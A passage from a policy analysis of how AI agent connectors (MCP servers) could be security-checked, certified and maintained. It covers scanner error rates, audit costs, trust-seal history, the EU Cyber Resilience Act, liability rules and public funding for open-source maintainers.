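In a command injection attack, an attacker slips an instruction into ordinary input and the computer runs it. A scanner can spot a missing version number from a single line, but command injection is hard to detect by pattern because the scanner has to work out whether a stranger's text can ever reach the code that runs commands. A certifier that refused every connector with a command-injection warning would reject about 126 connectors without the flaw to stop 26 with it. Checking all 152 by hand, at an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost about $585 per real case.

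The overall figure of 0.56 slightly understates the scanner's precision, because Kraishan sampled the same number of warnings from each type. Warnings of the most common type are fairly reliable, so about 68% of warnings across the whole census were probably real. But the estimates for each type are rough. Only one person judged the sample, and the true precision for command injection could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.31.

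Kraishan also found real flaws in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had passed. The average repository had 19 scanned files, so the share of connectors with a missed flaw could be a good deal higher than the share of files.

These errors make it hard to compare published figures. Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist* repeats a finding that more than a third of 2,614 MCP implementations are open to command injection. Kraishan's corrected estimate for the official registry is 0.18%. The samples and definitions differ, but some of the gap may also come from false alarms, since Kraishan's uncorrected figure was six times too high.

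Language models can judge context better than a list of patterns. The curl team rejected only four of the 45 reports it received from Anthropic's scanning service, but people had to read them all to find five security flaws. A certifier that used such a scanner would make fewer false accusations than one that relied on pattern matching, but it would still need staff to decide which findings mattered.

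### What an audit would cost a small tool

A human auditor can check things a scanner can't, such as whether a connector asks for more access than it needs. A two-day audit would cost $3,200 at the $200 an hour used in the Log4j example. That is more than half of the invented $6,000 budget for a year's upkeep, and four times the $800 in it for handling security reports. The audit would cost about $1 per user for a connector with 3,000 users and about $107 per user for one with 30.

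New versions add to the bill. The registry in Kraishan's census held an average of 3.4 versions per server after at most eleven months. At that average, auditing every version in full would cost about $10,700 per server. Most servers had only one version, but a few publishers who release constantly raise the average. If auditors examined only the changes in each later version, and this took two hours, the total would be about $4,100, still a large sum for an unpaid author.

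An AI review would be much cheaper. Suppose it cost $20 a version, and a person then spent an hour on each of the 10% of versions with serious warnings. Reviewing all 72,606 versions in the census would cost about $1.5 million for the AI and $0.7 million for the people. No hobbyist could organise this, but a large platform or foundation could. The review would cover connectors with no stars as easily as popular ones.

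### What happened when websites paid for trust seals

If tool authors pay for certificates, those without income will drop out first. The certifier also has reason to be lenient, since it earns a fee for each tool it approves and may lose customers if it is strict. Edelman found evidence of this in an earlier market.

In the 2000s, websites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved trust, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and searched them for spyware.

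By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million popular sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as trustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also looked at old membership lists and judged each site by its later behaviour. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that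 worse sites then benefited because users were slow to notice the decline.

A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. The group is too small to show that its seal marked better sites, but BBBOnLine clearly avoided TRUSTe's result. But its applicants waited longer, and it issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new members.

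TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. Its rules also dealt mainly with privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, so a site could pass one test and fail the other. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An AI user could easily make the same mistake about a "certified" connector.

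### Payment by platforms, buyers or insurers

Platforms such as Microsoft pay for their own reviews, so authors don't have to buy a certificate. A platform also suffers if a connector it approved harms its customers. But it gains most from checking popular connectors, and it may review tools that compete with its own.

Buyers have the most reason to want an honest audit, and thirty firms could split the cost of one instead of each commissioning their own. But once they published the result, other firms could use it without paying.

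An insurer can have a reason to pay for an audit because its own money is at risk. Suppose one insurer covers 600 firms that use the invoice connector, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing $2,000 through it. The insurer expects to pay $12,000 a year in claims. A $3,200 audit that halved the risk would save it $6,000. With only 30 insured firms, the audit would save $300 and would not be worthwhile. An insurer would audit a little-known connector only if a failure could be very expensive, for example because it has access to payroll.

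The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already combines insurance with certification, but for whole AI agents, not connectors. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares the idea to crash tests and to cheaper car insurance for cars with airbags. He expects agents that pass the company's audit to get better terms. AIUC tests agents every quarter, while outside firms such as Schellman and BSI examine the vendor's documents and procedures.

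Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out several conflicts of interest. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. AIUC also works with other insurers, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays.

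### When a certified tool changes

Connectors can change faster than auditors can review them. The registry entries for many servers in Kraishan's census changed on the day of publication, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Most of these changes were harmless, but a certificate for one version is not evidence that the next is safe.

One answer is to keep testing. Scorecard's badge updates whenever the repository changes, and Microsoft monitors certified connectors for faults and security problems. Quarterly tests are too slow to stop an attack. If a malicious change came at a random time, the next test would be about 45 days away on average, whereas Koi Security exposed postmark-mcp in about a week.

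Another answer is to tie the certificate to one version. The certifier calculates a fingerprint from the package's contents, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character. The certifier then signs a statement with the fingerprint, the date and the test results. Before running the connector, the client recalculates the fingerprint. If it differs from the signed one, the client warns the user that nobody has certified this version.

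This would have shown that version sixteen of postmark-mcp was unchecked. But like pinning, it can delay urgent security fixes, because users who insist on a certificate have to wait for the certifier. A quick automated check could provide a temporary certificate, but it might approve something harmful.

A certifier can fingerprint a remote connector's tool descriptions but not the code its operator is running. Microsoft therefore requires publishers to resubmit a connector when they add tools or make other significant changes. A dishonest publisher would not resubmit, and monitoring might miss a server that behaves normally while secretly copying data.

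### Certifying future upkeep

No test can prove that somebody will repair a tool next year, but a certifier can check whether its maintainer has repaired it so far. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's tiers for SDKs come closest to this. The project calculates response times from public records, such as the time between a bug report and its first label. An SDK can lose its tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks or if problems go unanswered for two months.

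The official tiers don't cover connectors. Response times would also show little about a connector with 30 users, because it might not receive a serious bug report all year. A catalogue could instead make a test call every day and record how long the connector stayed broken after the outside service changed. Authors would not have to pay or fill in a form, and a long failure would alert users that the maintainer might have left. The catalogue would need a test account with each outside service, which is easy to get for Gmail but much harder for a hospital's records system.

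## Legal duties on companies and public funding

A government can make companies responsible for the free software in their products, as the European Union has done by law, or it can pay maintainers from taxes, as Germany has done since 2022.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning people or companies that develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The rules can apply to free products, but only if the manufacturer supplies them as part of a commercial activity.

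A manufacturer must design the product securely and handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. These duties cover the whole product, including open-source components that others wrote. Before building in a component, the manufacturer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the component doesn't make the product unsafe. For example, it can check whether the component receives regular security updates, look for known flaws in public databases or run its own tests. If the manufacturer later finds a flaw in the component, it must tell the maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written.

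The law treats foundations and non-commercial authors more lightly. The fines in the table come from *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a Linux Foundation report (Lawson, 2026).

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who markets a product under their own name as a commercial activity | Secure design, due diligence, security updates, reporting of attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
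| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
| Non-commercial author | Somebody who publishes open-source software without making money from it | None | None |

The Linux Foundation probably counts as a steward for MCP and its SDKs, because it hosts them and companies build them into products. A steward must have a policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, but it doesn't have to fix any itself. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the European Commission did not clarify whether incidental support is enough to make an organisation a steward, so a company that lends an engineer to a connector for a few weeks may not know whether it counts as one.

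Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products. A manufacturer that learns of such an attack has 24 hours to send a warning, 72 hours to send details and, once a fix is available, 14 days to send a final report. The duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). A software developer interviewed in *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026) considered this first requirement manageable.

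Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the bodies that write the technical standards two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The proposal did not change the Act's dates, so manufacturers will have less time to apply the standards.

### A hobbyist's free connector

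Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, publishes her invoice connector on npm and earns nothing from it. She has no duties under the Act, and hosting the package doesn't by itself give npm any. Regular releases don't make her work commercial, and neither does a company's sponsorship alone. The Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms that free, non-commercial software is generally exempt, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. The guidance isn't legally binding, but national authorities are likely to follow it.

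Ana could become a manufacturer if she charged for the connector, used it to sell another service or sold technical support for more than it cost to provide. Donations above her costs could also count as commercial income, but the Act does not specify whether unpaid time counts as a cost. Suppose she works 60 hours a year, spends $200 on test accounts and receives $5,000 in donations. If her time counts at $100 an hour, her costs are $6,200 and the donations don't cover them, but if only the $200 counts, the donations are 25 times her costs. The Act does exempt people who accept donations without intending to make a profit.

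The exemption spares hobbyists from legal work they could not afford, but it also discourages them from earning money from maintenance. A company that needs Ana's help might do better to sponsor her than to buy a support contract, because the contract is more likely to make her a manufacturer. In Lawson's survey, carried out before the final guidance, 61% of non-commercial developers were unsure of their legal status.

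A software vendor that gives away a connector to attract subscribers to, say, its accounting service is probably acting commercially, since the connector helps it sell that service. The Act may therefore cover many of the most used local connectors while exempting most of the long tail.

### The same connector inside a paid agent

Suppose a company builds Ana's code into an agent that people install on their computers, and sells that agent in the EU in 2028. The company is the manufacturer of the whole product and must handle flaws in her connector as well as in its own code. Ana still has no duties, so she doesn't have to answer the company's questions or accept its fixes.

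If Ana stops maintaining the connector, the company has to repair its copy, replace it or remove it. This duty doesn't depend on how many stars or users the connector has, so it could lead companies to pay for upkeep that popularity-based grants wouldn't fund. Other users benefit if the company publishes its repairs. However, the Act only requires the company to share vulnerability fixes with whoever maintains the component, and an abandoned connector may have no maintainer.

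The same duty also means that each extra connector adds to a company's costs. At the hypothetical $6,000 a year per connector, five years of upkeep would cost $30,000 for one connector and $9 million for 300, so a company might keep the 20 most popular and drop the rest.

It could also sell the agent without connectors and let users add their own. The due-diligence rule covers components that a manufacturer integrates, and the Act's introductory text refers to the "design and development phase". An agent may find and install a connector at the user's request months after the sale. The Act does not settle whether the company has then integrated it, and companies have an obvious reason to argue that they haven't. It is also uncertain whether directories count as distributors. Hosting open-source packages isn't enough, but supplying them as part of a business could be. A distributor must check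 that a product carries the manufacturer's declaration of conformity.

### A connector on somebody else's server

Under the Commission's final guidance, the Act does not cover software that people only access remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That would exclude Ana's connector if she runs it on a server and users only send it requests, because they never receive a product. By the same reasoning, the Act may not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

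The European Union law covers a remote service as part of a product if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the company that sells the installed agent runs a copy of Ana's connector for it, the company is probably responsible for that server. If the agent calls Ana's own server instead, the company is probably not responsible for her code, but it must still consider the connection when it assesses its product's risks.

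This could encourage companies to rely on independent servers, whose code they can't inspect, instead of packages they would have to maintain. Another EU law, NIS2, sets security duties for medium-sized and larger cloud providers, but Ana is too small for it to apply. Data protection law would still apply if her server handled personal information. Larger providers can face overlapping rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance leaves some cloud services subject to both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

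### Who pays when a connector causes harm

Fines under the Act don't compensate victims, but a separate EU directive on product liability lets them claim compensation from manufacturers for damage caused by defective software, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a missing security update can count as a defect. Non-commercial open-source authors are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects in that code.

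The directive protects individuals against harms such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal files. It does not cover a firm whose connector sends the firm's invoices to a thief. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier. If it installed Ana's connector itself, it would probably have nobody to claim from, because her licence disclaims liability. The directive gives companies a reason to maintain connectors in consumer products, but little added reason to maintain the specialised business tools in the long tail.

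### Official security attestations

Due diligence duplicates work, as private company registries do, because 30 manufacturers may each check the same connector. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes that assess open-source software against some or all of the Act's security requirements. Authors would not have to pay, because a manufacturer, a user or a public authority could commission the assessment. Other manufacturers could then rely on it as part of their own checks.

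No such programme was running by mid-2026. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) says that the Commission has hired contractors to help develop the attestations and will speed up the work. Whether little-known tools benefit depends on the programme's design. If each assessment costs thousands of euros, buyers will probably commission them only for popular components, and each buyer will wait for another to pay.

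### How companies have responded so far

Companies could respond to the Act by paying maintainers, sending them questionnaires or dropping small components. Most duties don't apply yet, so it is too early to tell which response will be most common. The best evidence is Lawson's survey of 843 people in early 2026, about 200 of whom answered the questions for manufacturers.

Of the manufacturers, 51% relied passively on open-source projects to publish security fixes, and only 32% produced a list of components for every product. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* that many organisations keep private forks of open-source packages when a project refuses to fix a flaw or has reached the end of its life. The average organisation had 86 such forks and spent about $258,000 on them each release cycle, or $3,000 per fork.

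If 30 companies each kept a fork of Ana's connector at that price, they would together spend $90,000 per cycle, while paying her to maintain it for a year would cost $6,000. Lawson argues that costs like these may push companies to contribute to the original projects. That is plausible, but the companies would first have to discover that they all use the same connector. The Linux Foundation gains when companies support its projects, and it drew the survey sample partly from its own subscribers. The survey doesn't show that the Act caused the forks, and many may predate the law.

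The evidence on paperwork is anecdotal. In January 2022, after the Log4j flaw, a large company sent Daniel Stenberg of curl a list of security questions and asked for answers within 24 hours. Curl didn't use Log4j, and the company wasn't a customer. The Act gives companies more reasons to send such letters, though authors may ignore them. Nobody appears to have measured how often companies drop a small component because checking it costs too much.

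### Compliance costs and the American approach

The burden is heaviest for small companies, because much of the legal work costs the same whatever a product earns. They also depend more on open source software. In Lawson's survey, 62% of small and medium-sized firms used it for more than three-quarters of their products, compared with 35% of larger firms. Among small and medium-sized European manufacturers, 47% expected to raise prices to cover the cost of complying.

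Some costs come from overlapping rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) argues that companies must report the same incident under several laws with different deadlines, which leaves less time to fix it. As an industry group, DIGITALEUROPE has reason to stress the burden, but a single form would help small firms without weakening protection. The EU has also paid for free tools that list a product's components and prepare the required documents (Loungou, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*, 2026).

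The United States has no general law of this kind. Instead, from 2022 the government told federal agencies to buy software only from companies that attested to secure development practices. The White House withdrew that common requirement in January 2026, arguing that it put paperwork ahead of security, and let each agency decide what to ask for. American companies that sell in the EU must still follow the European rules. In Lawson's survey, 72% of respondents in the United States and Canada knew little or nothing about those rules.

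### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany's federal government has funded open-source maintenance since October 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. Maintainers anywhere in the world can apply. The agency considers how widely people use the software, how much other software depends on it, how vulnerable it is and whether the work serves the public. It then pays maintainers as they complete agreed tasks.

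By late 2024 the agency had committed about €23 million to some 60 projects, an average of nearly €400,000 each. It agreed to spend almost €600,000 on Log4j, which let volunteer maintainers work on it for pay. The same sum would maintain about 100 connectors for a year at €6,000 each. The agency has also funded curl and the tools behind the RubyGems registry.

Its rules suit shared components better than connectors. It has asked for proposals worth at least €50,000, enough to maintain Ana's connector for more than eight years. Several authors could apply together, but software for end users and tools with few dependents would still score badly. A newer fellowship pays individual maintainers, including those who look after several small components, so it might suit the author of a dozen connectors.

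The evidence of results is mostly a record of completed work, such as PHP's security audit. Nobody appears to have compared funded projects with similar ones the agency turned down.

### The proposed European fund

In July 2025 a study commissioned by GitHub proposed a European version of the German agency, with at least €350 million from the EU's next seven-year budget, or €50 million a year. If spent on nothing else, €50 million a year could maintain about 8,300 connectors at €6,000 each, a sixth of the records in the official MCP registry in October 2026. OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026) renewed the call in May 2026, with support from companies, maintainers and researchers.

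The Commission answered on 3 June with a plan for an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. The strategy, as released by the Council of the European Union, says the instrument would fund the maintenance and security of "essential components", but does not give it a budget. It estimates that all its open-source measures together need about €2 billion over seven years, from public and private sources. It estimates that computer chips need €120 billion in extra investment. The open-source money depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which was still a proposal in June.

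In *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*, the Open Source Initiative welcomes the plan as an answer to its own request for a fund. In *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, welcomes continuing support for maintenance but considers the total funding small.

The instrument would also create a European capacity to fork projects, so a public body could take over an important component when its maintainer leaves. The Commission plans to measure success by the share of listed critical dependencies that receives support, and a connector with 30 users is unlikely to be listed.

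The Cyber Resilience Act could improve the list, because authorities can ask manufacturers for the component lists of their products and combine the results without naming the companies. Unlike most public dependency data, these component lists would include any connectors that companies have built into their products. They would still omit connectors that users install themselves and independent remote connectors.

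### Whether public money has reached connectors

There seems to be no public record of a government grant for an agent connector or for the official MCP Registry. The Commission's strategy mentions "agentic frameworks" as a possible area for new open-source projects, but that concerns building new software, not maintaining existing software.

The closest match in size is the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, which has put about €190 million into more than 1,700 projects since 2018. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes part of the money, typically makes first grants of €5,000 to €50,000, so even its smallest awards could pay for most of a year's work on Ana's connector. The European Commission reports that 74% of the funded projects continued successfully after their first grant and that 32% obtained further funding. The grants don't account for all of this success, because promising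 projects are more likely to win them and some would have continued anyway. Current projects end by 2027. The Open Source Initiative expects the programme to expand under a new name, the Open Internet Stack, though the strategy describes the Stack mainly as a catalogue of European software.

Governments have come closer to supporting the package registries that distribute connectors. Besides Germany's money for RubyGems, the US National Science Foundation was ready to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million to improve the security of Python and PyPI. The Python Software Foundation withdrew its application in October 2025. The grant's terms would have barred it from running, in any part of its work, diversity programmes that the government considered unlawful, and would have let the government reclaim money already spent.

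### Objections to public funding

The Python case shows that political conditions can cost a registry money that would have protected all its users. European funding has its own political aim of reducing dependence on foreign technology. A European hospital may rely on a connector to an American service such as Slack, but a fund for technological independence has little reason to pay for its maintenance. An independent committee with published criteria could limit politically motivated choices, though politicians would still set its budget.

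Taxpayers would also be helping rich companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use the same free components as everyone else, and according to the strategy, large American and Chinese firms provide much of the money for open-source foundations. If governments paid more, those firms could pay less. Governments could reduce this risk by asking large users to match public grants.

This objection is weaker for specialised connectors used mainly by small firms, schools or hospitals. A public fund could do the most good there, since no rich company would pay to maintain them. But it would need to make grants of a few thousand euros, despite the cost of assessing each applicant, and find tools that are not on any list of critical software.
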